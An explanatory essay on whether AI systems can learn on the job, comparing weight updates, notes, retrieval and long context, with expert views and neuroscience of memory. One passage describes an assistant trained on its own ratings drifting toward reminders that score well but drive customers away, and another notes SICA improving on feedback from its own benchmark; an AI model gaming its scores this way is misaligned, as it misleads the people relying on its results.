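The rules for the storage test require testers to ask the questions in a new session, so that the context window can't supply the answer. Testers must also disable external tools, such as internet search. The rules don't mention saved memories, chat history or any other product memory feature.

This makes the zero hard to interpret. When the definition came out in October 2025, ChatGPT could already save memories and draw on past conversations. With those features on, GPT-5 would probably have remembered a request for the Oxford comma and earned at least some credit. The testers may have switched the features off or counted them as external tools. Or ChatGPT may have failed even with them on, which would be a more interesting result. *Continual Learning* says that Hendrycks and colleagues give little detail on how they scored individual abilities.

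If the rules do exclude memory features, GPT-5 could only have scored 0. A new session starts with an empty context, the fixed weights never held the information from earlier sessions, and the model has no tool to retrieve it, so its answers can only be guesses. Every later model with fixed weights would also score 0, however much companies improved the software around it.

For the same reason, the zeros for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are not evidence of a flat trend. A test that gives no credit until the weights change would show a flat line even if memory products were improving quickly. *Continual Learning* nevertheless reads the zeros as a flat trend, and argues that nobody can forecast AGI while one of its requirements shows no measurable progress.

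Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. So we can't infer from the zero how ChatGPT's new dreaming system would do on these questions, with or without its memory switched on.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude tools because they want to measure each ability by itself. They think a serious weakness can go unnoticed when an AI uses a strength in another area to compensate for it, which they call a capability contortion. A psychologist testing a patient's memory takes away the patient's notebook for the same reason. The notebook may be very useful at home, but the psychologist would learn little about the patient's memory if the patient could use it during the test.

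They make separate arguments against long context and against retrieval.

A long context window compensates for missing long-term storage with working memory. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into the window, and the model will behave for a while as if it had learned it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, that so much text can overload the model's attention, and that it fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. An assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens each working day would fill a one-million-token window in 20 working days, or about a month.

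In their view, retrieval hides two weaknesses. One is that models can't reliably recall what is already in their weights, so they make things up. Search hides this by giving them the right answer to copy. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5, without internet access, gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Hendrycks and colleagues require a rate below 5%. An assistant could have this problem even if it remembered every conversation with its user, because the problem concerns knowledge already in its weights.

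The more important weakness here is that the model has no lasting memory of its own experience that it can update. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that developers can point a retrieval system at private documents, but say it only fetches facts from a database. They don't think this can replace the integrated memory a system needs for real learning and for understanding a person over time. It would be hard to get the bookkeeper's third-year knowledge of the firm by looking up one old email at a time.

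This is a reasonable defence of the model's zero, but a weaker defence of the claim that AI systems lack long-term memory, because it is unclear where the system ends. A patient's notebook is not part of the patient, but ChatGPT's memory ships with ChatGPT. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real solution might be a module such as a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the weights, which would also be an addition to the original model. They describe what is missing as "a persistent, updatable store for private interactions", a description that would also fit the profile that dreaming rewrites.

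The paper is also inconsistent about workarounds. GPT-5 took the test in its automatic mode, which lets it write out intermediate steps before answering. This uses skill with text to make up for limited reasoning, but the test allowed it.

A better argument for the sceptics' position is that the workarounds are brittle and will break down over long periods. People can test this by giving an assistant with notes and retrieval a varied job for a year. The sceptics would be right to discount its memory if it broke down after three weeks, but it would be odd to keep calling that memory an illusion if the assistant worked well all year.

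Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition with 32 others, also wrote an article with Laura Hiscott, to which Hendrycks contributed. Khoja and Hiscott call for a dedicated solution to the memory problem, "perhaps in the form of durable weight updates". They argue that most of the other gaps between GPT-5 and AGI need only ordinary engineering, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough. They expect it to be about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and probably not as large as the invention of the type of network that all these models use.

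### How much data learning takes

A model that updated its weights after every working day might still learn poorly because it needed far too many examples. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning and data efficiency as separate problems for this reason.

Suppose customers dispute 12 of the firm's invoices a year. The bookkeeper learns something from the first dispute, and after three or four she has a sense of which invoices will cause trouble. A system that needed 5,000 disputes to learn the same thing would take more than 400 years. It would technically have continual learning, since its weights would change after each dispute and it might forget nothing, but it would be of no use to the firm.

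Pooling would help with part of this. If a thousand similar firms used the same system, it would encounter 5,000 disputes in five months and learn about disputes in general. But it would still have very few examples of how this firm's customer in Lyon behaves, and much of an experienced employee's value comes from that kind of local knowledge.

Greenblatt agrees that current models learn less from each example than people do. He adds that they are worse at reliably judging whether they have done something well, which limits what they can learn without feedback. But he sees both as differences of degree, and says models are improving on both. Patel, writing about computer use, had seen no public evidence that models suddenly needed less data.

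The objection applies mainly to learning in the weights. Within a context window, models can learn from very little. One rewritten paragraph was enough to improve the next suggestion Patel got. A sceptic can reply that this learning is lost when the session ends, except for what somebody can put in a note. Learning in the weights lasts, but so far it needs a lot of data. Models therefore don't yet learn quickly and retain what they learn, as a good employee does.

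### Hassabis on what is missing

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said repeatedly in early 2026 that memory remained an open problem, even though he had a commercial reason to say that Gemini's memory was good enough. About a week after Google announced Personal Intelligence, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window.

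At a summit in New Delhi on 18 February, Hassabis described today's models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that Hassabis instead wanted systems that learn from experience while in use, adapt to their context, and personalise themselves to users and tasks. Personal Intelligence already does some of this personalising, but it doesn't learn from experience while in use.

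Hassabis told Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator that continual learning, long-term reasoning and "some aspects of memory" were still unsolved, which implies that he regards other aspects as solved. Their live conversation appeared on 29 April 2026 as an episode of Y Combinator's *How to Build the Future*.

Hassabis's complaint about context windows differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. In Y Combinator's video of the conversation, *Demis Hassabis*, he compares the window to working memory, as Anthropic does, and says a million tokens is plenty for most of what people should use it for. He objects that developers try to put everything in, including things that are unimportant or wrong, which he calls "pretty brute force". He wants better selection, which a system could in principle achieve by improving its notes and searches while its weights stay fixed. He lists continual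 learning separately, and his remark about frozen models suggests he thinks it will require changes to the model itself.

These are a well-placed expert's judgements, and he gave no measurements with them. He also made them before Anthropic announced dreaming in May and OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in June. Both systems are meant to do some of the selecting he asked for.

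## The case that notes, retrieval and long context are enough

Better selection of text would address Hassabis's complaint about context windows. Some writers on AI, and the head of Anthropic, think it could also do most of what people use long-term memory for. They argue that models have strengths people lack, which make up for much of what is missing, but they don't claim that models learn as people do.

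### Rereading in place of remembering

*Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good*, a post from early 2026 on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the fullest version of the argument. "Prosaic" means the plan needs no theoretical breakthrough. The argument starts from the limits of people, who read slowly and can hold only a few things in mind. The bookkeeper can't reread three years of letters before she writes to the customer in Lyon, so she has to rely on what she has already absorbed.

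A model can reread its notes much faster than a person could. In the discussion below the post, the author estimates that a person reads perhaps ten words a second and a model about 100,000. At those rates, a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take a person about 21 hours without a break and a model less than eight seconds. Even if the figure for models is ten times too high, the model would finish in 75 seconds. The author therefore compares a model loading its notes to a person recalling something rather than looking it up.

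Most jobs eventually produce more text than a context window can hold. The author proposes that the model write short memories after each task, which load into every later session, and detailed documentation, which stays on disk until the model needs it. A memory might record that the company prefers German, or which folder holds the documentation. The author already runs software projects this way with Claude.

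Keeping notes takes far less data than training a model. The author thinks a day's work yields too little data for fine-tuning but plenty for a useful page of notes.

Notes give a model information without making it more capable. The argument relies on new models for that. AI companies release one every few months, usually with more recent knowledge and better skills, and it can use its predecessor's notes. Suppose a model has a one-million-token context window and reserves half of it for memories, leaving the rest for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the 500,000 tokens in 50 days. By then a new model may be out, perhaps with a longer window. It can condense the notes and continue the work for another 50 days or so.

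The author made up these numbers and considers them pessimistic, because many memories could simply point to a file. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

The weakest step is the one about new releases. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that companies don't train new models on each user's context. The next model may be better at bookkeeping, but its only information about this firm will be what is in the notes and files. Another commenter, who publishes on Gwern.net, recommends putting documentation online so that it enters the training data of later models. That works for a public website, but an export firm can't publish its disputes with customers.

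Assistants already keep notes but still don't learn much from them, which the author attributes to weaknesses in the models. To write a good note, a model has to identify which of its information comes from the current session and predict how a fresh copy of itself will use the note. Models have been poor at this, and some bring up notes where they don't belong.

The author thinks companies could train models to write and use notes well. After finishing a task, the model would write notes, and a fresh copy would attempt further tasks with them. Training would reward good results on all the tasks and penalise long notes. About one in ten of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so the model would also learn when to ignore its notes. This training would happen before release, and the weights could stay fixed afterwards. As far as the author knows, nobody has tested this particular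 scheme.

### Replies to Patel

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, disputes the saxophone comparison. A user can give the next "student" millions of tokens of instructions, build tools for it, and send in the same student in the same mental state as often as they like, which no music teacher can do. Mowshowitz is also confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The robot would then produce the music even though the model hadn't learned to play.

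Mowshowitz's answers to Patel's other complaints are more practical. If four paragraphs are enough to show a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a collection of good examples. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, a comment in the code could explain why the optimisation is there, though Mowshowitz admits he doesn't know whether this would work yet. He also thinks Patel's hundred hours are little compared with what employers put into people, who in many jobs take years to become profitable.

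But Mowshowitz doesn't think notes have solved continual learning. He expects notes, together with LoRA adapters and similar tricks, to handle the kind of preferences Patel describes, but says they don't enable radical changes. His main claim is that models about as capable as those of 2025 could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would build new workflows around them.

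In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objects to comparing language models with people. He likens the AI industry to aircraft makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He expects language model systems to learn continually as companies scale them up and give them more context, though in a different way from people.

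The analogy is a good reason not to insist on changing the weights just because brains change their connections, but it doesn't show that notes, retrieval and long context will work instead. The 737 counts as a success because it carries passengers, and a memory system would similarly have to succeed at the tasks that require memory.

### Amodei on learning in context

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. He explained his reasons more fully in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

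Amodei thinks training before release already gives models broader knowledge than any person has. In-context learning then works something like learning on the job, though he calls it a little weaker and more short-term. He estimates that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He says the two together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning a large number of AI systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners. He added that he didn't know for sure, and that Anthropic was also working on continual learning in a single model and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

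Days of learning fall far short of the six months that Patel asked about. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, estimates that a person at work reads and thinks the equivalent of about 100,000 tokens a day. At that rate, six months come to 18 million tokens, or 18 times what a one-million-token window can hold. To cover that period, an assistant would need either a much larger window or notes that leave out most of what happened.

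Patel objected that context windows had hardly grown in two years and that models get worse as the windows fill. Amodei called both engineering problems that companies can solve by training on longer texts and finding enough computer memory to process them. He is in a good position to know, but his company sells the models, and he gave no measurements.

### A coding assistant and a video editor

Programming supports this view best. A program is text, and so are its documentation, its tests and the record of past changes. Amodei says a model can pick up by reading the code what might take a new programmer six months to learn. He reports that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves, and that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

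Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an outside memory, and that he doesn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it would mean that the context window can supply everything an employee learns on the job. Although they largely agree about how the coding assistant gets its knowledge, they disagree about how many jobs are like programming.

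Even in programming, the written record may be incomplete. Patel mentioned a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on projects they knew well, felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. This may be because they knew things about their projects that were not in the code, but the study doesn't establish that, and it used older models than the ones Amodei was describing.

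Video editing is harder, because much of what Patel's editors learn about his taste is difficult to put into words. Amodei expects a future AI to watch the earlier interviews, read what people say about them online, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thinks the main obstacle is getting AI to use a computer reliably. Patel replied that even an AI with perfect computer skills couldn't take over the job if he had no way to help it improve.

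A screen recording of an editor's work also takes many more tokens than text. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens for each screenshot and two screenshots a second, so one million tokens cover only about half an hour. An eight-hour day would take 14.4 million tokens, nearly as many as six months of reading and thinking.

An assistant wouldn't need to keep all of that. It could store transcripts, lists of cuts and Patel's messages, which are small. But a list of cuts shows that the editor removed a pause at minute 41 and kept one at minute 52, usually without the reason. The model would have to infer the reason from many such choices, and it would miss anything Patel said in person that nobody wrote down.

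Patel's ratings suggest that assistants improve partly through new releases. His rating rose from five out of ten in June 2025 to perhaps seven out of ten, for picking clips, by February 2026. These are rough impressions of slightly different tasks. But if the improvement is real, it probably came from better models, because Patel was still complaining that he couldn't teach them.

### Can notes make an expert?

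Sceptics reply that access to an expert's notes does not make someone an expert. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that people who rely on notes tend not to memorise them, while experts know their field because it has reshaped their brains. Notes also take up working memory that the reader could use for thinking.

Another commenter argues that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't become one of the world's best players by reading roughly as many games as a top player has studied. The post's author replies that Claude can already play an invented game to some extent after reading the rules and some examples, and that if it wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, the next copy would play better. The commenter accepts that models can pick up rules this way but doubts that they can acquire deep skills. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*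 offers a possible reason: in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones.

This objection is serious at the frontier of a field, where an employee may have to become fluent in a theory that didn't exist when the model was trained. It matters less for most office work. Mowshowitz thinks most white-collar hours involve little that is specific to one person or builds up in subtle ways. A model that already writes well, knows accounting and can use a chess program may need only the local details.

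Tacit knowledge is also less of an obstacle if the assistant keeps examples as well as rules. The bookkeeper's firm, for example, can keep the letters from every disputed invoice. At 12 disputes a year, the firm would have 36 cases after three years, which a model could reread before each new invoice. The model could use the pattern in them without anyone having to put it into words. Whether it would find the same pattern as the bookkeeper is an open question, and the answer may be different for a subtle change in a customer's tone than for a late payment.

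When a model reads a passage, it computes a large set of internal numbers. Epoch AI suggests that developers could train and store such numbers as a denser record of experience than a written summary. The model's weights would stay fixed, but users could no longer read what the assistant had stored.

### What would test this view

If notes are enough, an assistant that keeps them should get better at a job over several months while the model stays the same. It should improve on new cases as well as repeated ones, and lose most of the gain if someone deletes its notes. Testers would have to keep the same model throughout, because otherwise a new release could cause the improvement, as it may have done with Patel's clips.

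Stronger models should also gain more from keeping notes, because they should write and use them better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that gains from written instructions largely faded when the tasks changed, but it tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B. The view would be much harder to defend if the best models showed the same pattern.

When a company replaces a model, the new one should be able to use the old one's notes to do the job at least as well from the first day. The notes must also stay manageable. *When Memories Get Good* says the plan would fail if a job always required several books' worth of information in context, that information grew faster than context windows, and later models couldn't condense it.

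Some supporters have given dates. The same author expects this kind of learning to become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. In February 2026, Amodei guessed, at odds of about 50/50, that in one to three years Patel would have no preference between an AI and a human editor after working with each for six months. Patel had earlier offered an even bet on 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as well as a person, and Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on an earlier date. Lambert forecast that ChatGPT's grasp of context would "start to appear magical" within 18 months, but this is too vague to check.

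## The case that memory is arriving by degrees

Some people who expect AI systems to learn on the job think this ability will come gradually, not all at once. They think models already learn from experience to some extent and are getting better at it, and that forecasters should judge each release by how much it adds. Patel holds a version of this view even though he thinks memory is badly lacking today.

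### Greenblatt's reply to Patel

Patel had objected that reinforcement learning (RL) needs a purpose-built practice environment for each part of a job. Greenblatt began his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast with a guess about how people learn at work. Someone does a task, notices whether it went well or badly, and becomes more or less likely to do it that way again. Greenblatt thinks the brain does something like an RL update at that point. Sometimes a colleague judges the result, and sometimes people judge it themselves.

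If he is right, a model could learn from ordinary work in the same way. The bookkeeper's assistant would send a reminder to a late payer, and training would adjust its weights slightly based on the result. At present this would work worse than human learning because models, in Greenblatt's view, are poor at checking their own work and learn too little from each example.

Self-verification, in which a learner judges its own work, has to be robust, meaning that the judgments stay correct even as training pushes the learner to score well. Suppose an assistant rates its own reminders to customers and slightly overrates the firm ones. A single wrong rating does little harm, but training on these ratings makes the reminders firmer, which raises the ratings further. After several hundred rounds, the assistant may be writing reminders that score very well but drive customers away. Outside feedback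 could correct this, but customers who switch suppliers seldom explain why.

Sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example, depends partly on working out what caused a success or failure. If a customer refuses to pay an invoice with a wrong address, a late date and an unexpected charge, the bookkeeper can usually find out which of the three was the reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole attempt, so a model may need many attempts to learn which step mattered.

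Companies compensate for how little models learn from each example by giving them far more examples. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel puts the sample efficiency of models in training at roughly a millionth of a person's, as an order-of-magnitude figure. A thousand copies of a model can try the same programming problem at once, each with an identical copy of the software. But they can't all practise buying things on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them, and nobody can rerun an election campaign a thousand times.

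Pooling users' data has the same limitation. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Tab model on more than 400 million requests a day, but the model only ever learns which edits programmers accept. Patel hasn't seen a model learn different things for different users this way.

Models need much less data to learn within a session than during training, and Dwarkesh Podcast gives figures that suggest why. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes of internal numbers for each token in its context. Its weights amount to only 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. Storing everything at the in-context rate would soon take an impractical amount of computer memory, so lasting learning needs some form of compression.

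How far models lag behind people also depends on what counts as a sample. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. But the program also plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one, so it uses a lot of computing to get by with little real experience. Doing the same for office work would require a good simulation of the office, which Patel considers much more speculative.

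Greenblatt gives no measurements to support his view that the gap is quantitative and narrowing. As of June 2025, he thought companies hadn't tried harder to make models learn during use because other weaknesses held models back more on most useful tasks, so companies could make easier gains elsewhere. If so, the lack of a product was little evidence of how hard the problem was.

He doesn't think AI has to match people's sample efficiency to have large effects. By his estimate, a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, roughly 3,300 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as a person, using no more computation per lifetime than a brain, could fit thousands of lifetimes of learning into one training run and would be vastly superhuman. Full parity would therefore be a very late milestone, and AI could be useful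 at learning on the job well before then.

### The precedent of in-context learning

Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compares continual learning to in-context learning. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its context. This ability was so striking that OpenAI's researchers titled their paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. But GPT-3 didn't solve in-context learning. Models have become better at it since, and Patel thinks they can still improve a lot in how well they understand their context and how much of it they can handle.

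He expects continual learning to follow the same course. A company will release a feature under that name, and it will be real progress, but models will still need years of work to learn as well as people do. He doesn't expect the first company to dominate the market, because users will work out how the feature was built and competitors will copy it. He also expects diminishing returns from experience. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, but the next thousand would mostly relearn the same things.

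The comparison doesn't specify which release corresponds to GPT-3. Anyone who counts notes as learning could say that release has already come out. Patel apparently would disagree, since he writes in June 2026 that he doesn't think a model can build up new skills by passing itself notes. The early version he describes there changes the model's weights. An AI works alongside someone for a week, and if it gets a thumbs up at the end, training transfers what it learned into the main model.

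In December, Patel also argued that AI companies' own spending shows they are still far from models that learn on the job. The companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which would be largely pointless if models could soon learn such things at work. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so a model would need separate training for each one, and the biologist has many other small tasks like this.

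A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that models might learn how to learn from the practice environments. If so, models trained in more of them should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once deployed. Ryan Greenblatt expects this to happen. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he proposes training models in a huge number of environments where they have to work out what is going on, resources are limited, and mistakes can leave them worse off.

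He sees progress in how well models get to know a large codebase. He estimates that after an hour, a 2026 model such as Claude Mythos 5 can understand one about as well as a programmer who has spent a few weeks on it, but not as well as one who has spent two years. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet could perhaps match a programmer after a day's work. These are one researcher's impressions, and they concern learning within a session, so they are evidence that models are learning faster but not that they keep more of what they learn.

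Memory could arrive by degrees and still arrive quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's first essay that the transition in the scenario is also gradual. Its fictional company adds a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, and takes more and more of the data from real work. The first version is clumsy, and a better one replaces it within the year. Kokotajlo expects the stages to follow each other quickly because AI will by then be speeding up AI research.

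### Five parts of an agent that can change

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 LessWrong sequence by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes in more detail how this might happen. By their definition, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes lasting updates while in use, which is more or less a yes-or-no question. How effectively it learns depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains knowledge and abilities from the updates, and how well it avoids catastrophic forgetting, all of which are matters of degree. The instruction and skill files that coding agents keep between sessions already count as an early form of continual learning.

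*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* lists five parts of an agent that can receive lasting updates. The examples here are for an agent at the bookkeeper's firm.

| Part | Possible update | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training on last month's disputed invoices | It is often unclear what to reward, and training can damage other abilities |
| Context window | Keeping the whole month's work in view | Models handle many interrelated details poorly |
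| Memory bank | Saving a note about the customer in Lyon | The agent has to fetch the note at the right moment |
| Scaffold, the program that calls the model | Adding a step that checks every total before an invoice goes out | Existing methods try only a narrow range of changes |
| Tools | Writing a small program that reads scanned invoices | A bad tool can make the agent permanently worse |

Researchers and companies have tried most of these. Cursor has updated the weights of Composer, its coding model, as often as every five hours, training on data from real use. SICA, an experimental coding agent, rewrote its own scaffold and tools and went from solving 17% of a set of programming problems to 53%. But SICA got its feedback from the benchmark itself, so the result doesn't show that it would improve as much on other work.

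The mechanisms could also work together. An agent might reason its way to a fix for a recurring problem, save it as a note and use it on the next few jobs. Later training could build the fix into the weights. People do something similar when they think hard about a problem the first time and deal with it almost automatically by the tenth.

The main reason to think effective continual learning could arrive soon is that companies have a strong incentive to develop it. AI companies particularly want agents that are good at AI research, a skill human researchers build through years of practice. Agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any person, but so far they have learned much less from it. Finding better ways to update agents is itself AI research, so improved agents could also help with the next improvement.

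A strong incentive doesn't show that the problem is easy, and the authors say they aren't confident about which mechanisms will work, how hard they will be to improve, or when AI will automate remote work. *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, their small survey of AI safety researchers, found little consensus, and answers to each forecasting question differed by 70 percentage points.

### Common ground with the other two views

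People who hold this view, like those who think notes are enough, believe that changes to text can count as learning and that large gains may not need a breakthrough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* observes that newer models make better use of their memories, and expects this to continue. Greenblatt thinks it very plausible that better continual learning will come mostly from building on in-context learning.

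Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his mind about the difficulty of the problem after working with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. When he gave it a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects and found, for example, that a dataset had needed an unexpected cleaning step two months before. *Perspectives on Continual Learning* quotes him as struggling to see how this is not "a kind of on-the-job learning". The model hadn't retained the lesson, but finding it in the files was good enough for that project.

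Subramani and colleagues nevertheless see a strong case that some parts of effective continual learning need changes to the weights. Models handle large amounts of interrelated material in the context window poorly, which limits how many new insights they can build on one another. This view is closer to that of the sceptics, and the two sides also agree that current models are very weak continual learners.

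They disagree with sceptics who think the gap is a difference in kind. In the comments on the LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one commenter describes an agent that saves a user's favourite colour in a database and can look it up at any time. The post's author says this is definitely not "real" continual learning. If real learning means forming concepts that the model didn't have before, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests it might, then an agent could keep ever better notes without getting any closer to it. This is a problem for anyone who cites better notes as evidence of gradual progress, but less of a problem for Greenblatt's argument about RL, because the updates he describes change the weights.

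### Could any release count as progress?

If memory arrives by degrees, a supporter can call almost any release a step forward. Before anyone had seen a product that a company called continual learning, Patel predicted that the first one would count as progress. He also defends moving the goalposts. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It hasn't done so, and he concludes there is more to intelligence and work than he had realised. He expects to say the same after substantial progress on continual learning.

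Each of these judgements is reasonable by itself, but a forecaster who counts every release as progress and sets a new target after each one has a view that no release could contradict. The definition by Subramani and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, and one respondent to their survey thought it wasn't rigorous enough to base a prediction on.

The best reply is to choose a scale before the release and measure against it. *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests in six fields that include software engineering, demand forecasting and strategic games, shows how this can work. Tasks in each field share a hidden pattern, such as an opponent's strategy, which a system can discover only by carrying something over from one task to the next. The tests measure gain, which separates what a system learned along the way from what it could already do. An assistant that gets 90% of invoices right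 in its first week and 91% after three months has learned very little, while one that goes from 60% to 80% has learned a lot, although its final score is lower.

Such a scale could show that a much-advertised memory feature adds nothing, and several years without a rise in gain would count against the gradual view. The systems tested so far have room to improve, and they often infer too much from what they have just seen.

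A gradual rise on the scale could still have sudden effects. Another reader on Dwarkesh Podcast largely accepts Patel's comparison with in-context learning but points out that automating all of an AI researcher's job is probably worth far more than automating 90% or 99% of it. The same may be true of more routine work. If an assistant can handle 95 of every 100 disputes, the firm still has to employ someone who knows the customers well enough to handle the other five.

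## Complementary learning systems: why brains learn at two speeds

Each of the three views appeals to how people learn, either as a standard that models fail to meet or as one they can safely ignore. According to complementary learning systems theory, a brain needs both a fast store for single episodes and a slow learner of general structure, because one network can't do both jobs well.

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly based the theory on studies of amnesia and on the successes and failures of small neural networks. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory and argued that AI agents need both systems too. Hassabis later described today's models as frozen.

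### Evidence from amnesia

A medical report from 1957 described a patient whom researchers call HM. Surgeons had removed large parts of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and of the surrounding tissue on both sides. HM's intellect was intact and he remembered the distant past. But he could form hardly any new memories of events, and he had lost many from the weeks and months before the operation.

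Other patients with this kind of damage show the same gradient. They lose recent memories and keep very old ones, and in some severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Memories seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and become independent of it later, since the damage should have destroyed the old ones too if they were still stored there.

Something outside the hippocampus must strengthen after an experience, because animals that lose the hippocampus can remember older events better than newer ones. McClelland and colleagues cite three animal studies that found this pattern. In two of them, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while rats that lost it after a longer interval did much better. These results contradict a simpler explanation, that the brain makes two copies of every memory at the start, a strong one in the hippocampus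 that fades quickly and a weak one elsewhere that lasts. The weak copy could only fade, so an animal without a hippocampus would never remember an older event better than a newer one.

The patients also keep some ability to learn. Over several sessions of practice, they get better at tracing a figure that they can see only in a mirror. Even people with very severe amnesia can gradually learn material through repeated exposure. *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks*, a paper that models memory consolidation, lists perceptual learning as another ability that survives. A slow kind of learning therefore happens elsewhere in the brain, without the hippocampus.

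### A fast store and a slow learner

Kumaran and colleagues give the example of someone who meets a lion at a watering hole. That person needs to learn to avoid the place after one encounter, and the theory assigns this job to the hippocampus. During the encounter, many areas of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, are active at once. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of this pattern of activity and quickly strengthens the connections between the pattern's parts. When the person next sees the watering hole, part of the pattern becomes active again, and the strengthened connections reactivate the rest, including the part that represents the lion. Researchers call this pattern completion.

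The hippocampus also has to keep similar episodes apart, which researchers call pattern separation. Suppose five cells stand for the Lyon customer, a disputed amount, Tuesday, Friday and a bad phone line. Ten other cells each respond to one pair of these features. The bookkeeper takes a call from Lyon about a disputed amount on Tuesday, and another on Friday. The calls share two of their three features, a 67% overlap. Each call also activates three pair cells, but only the cell for "Lyon and dispute" responds to both calls, so the overlap among pair cells is 33%.

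The brain appears to take this much further. In the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that does most of the separating, only an estimated 0.5% to 1% of cells are active for any one experience. Storing Friday's call can then leave the memory of Tuesday's call almost unchanged. But lessons from one call hardly carry over to the other, because the two memories share so little. The hippocampus also has limited capacity.

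In the neocortex, similar things activate overlapping groups of cells, so learning about robins changes some of the connections the brain uses for sparrows. McClelland and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this overlap with a small network designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart. They trained it on simple facts about plants and animals, going through the whole set 500 times. Early on, its internal pattern for an oak resembled the one for a canary. After 200 passes it had separated plants from animals, and after 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. They then taught it that a sparrow is a bird while it continued practising the other facts, and it gave the right answers about sparrows for every trait that robins and canaries share.

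This kind of learning has to be slow, partly because each experience is only one sample of how the world usually behaves. Let *w* be an estimate of how often the Lyon customer disputes an invoice. After each invoice, the estimate changes by the rule

*w* ← *w* + ε(*x* − *w*)

where *x* is 1 if the customer disputed the invoice and 0 if not, and ε is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, the estimate jumps to whatever happened last. With ε = 0.01, one invoice can move it by at most a hundredth, and it reflects roughly the last few hundred invoices. McClelland and colleagues use a rule of this form for the connection between two cells. Large steps cause another problem in a network with many connections. The right change to one connection depends on the values of the others, so if they all change a lot at once they tend to overshoot.

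### Catastrophic interference

If the neocortex used a high learning rate, it could in principle record the lion by itself. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested what happens to a network that learns this way, in an experiment described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, such as 3 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero.

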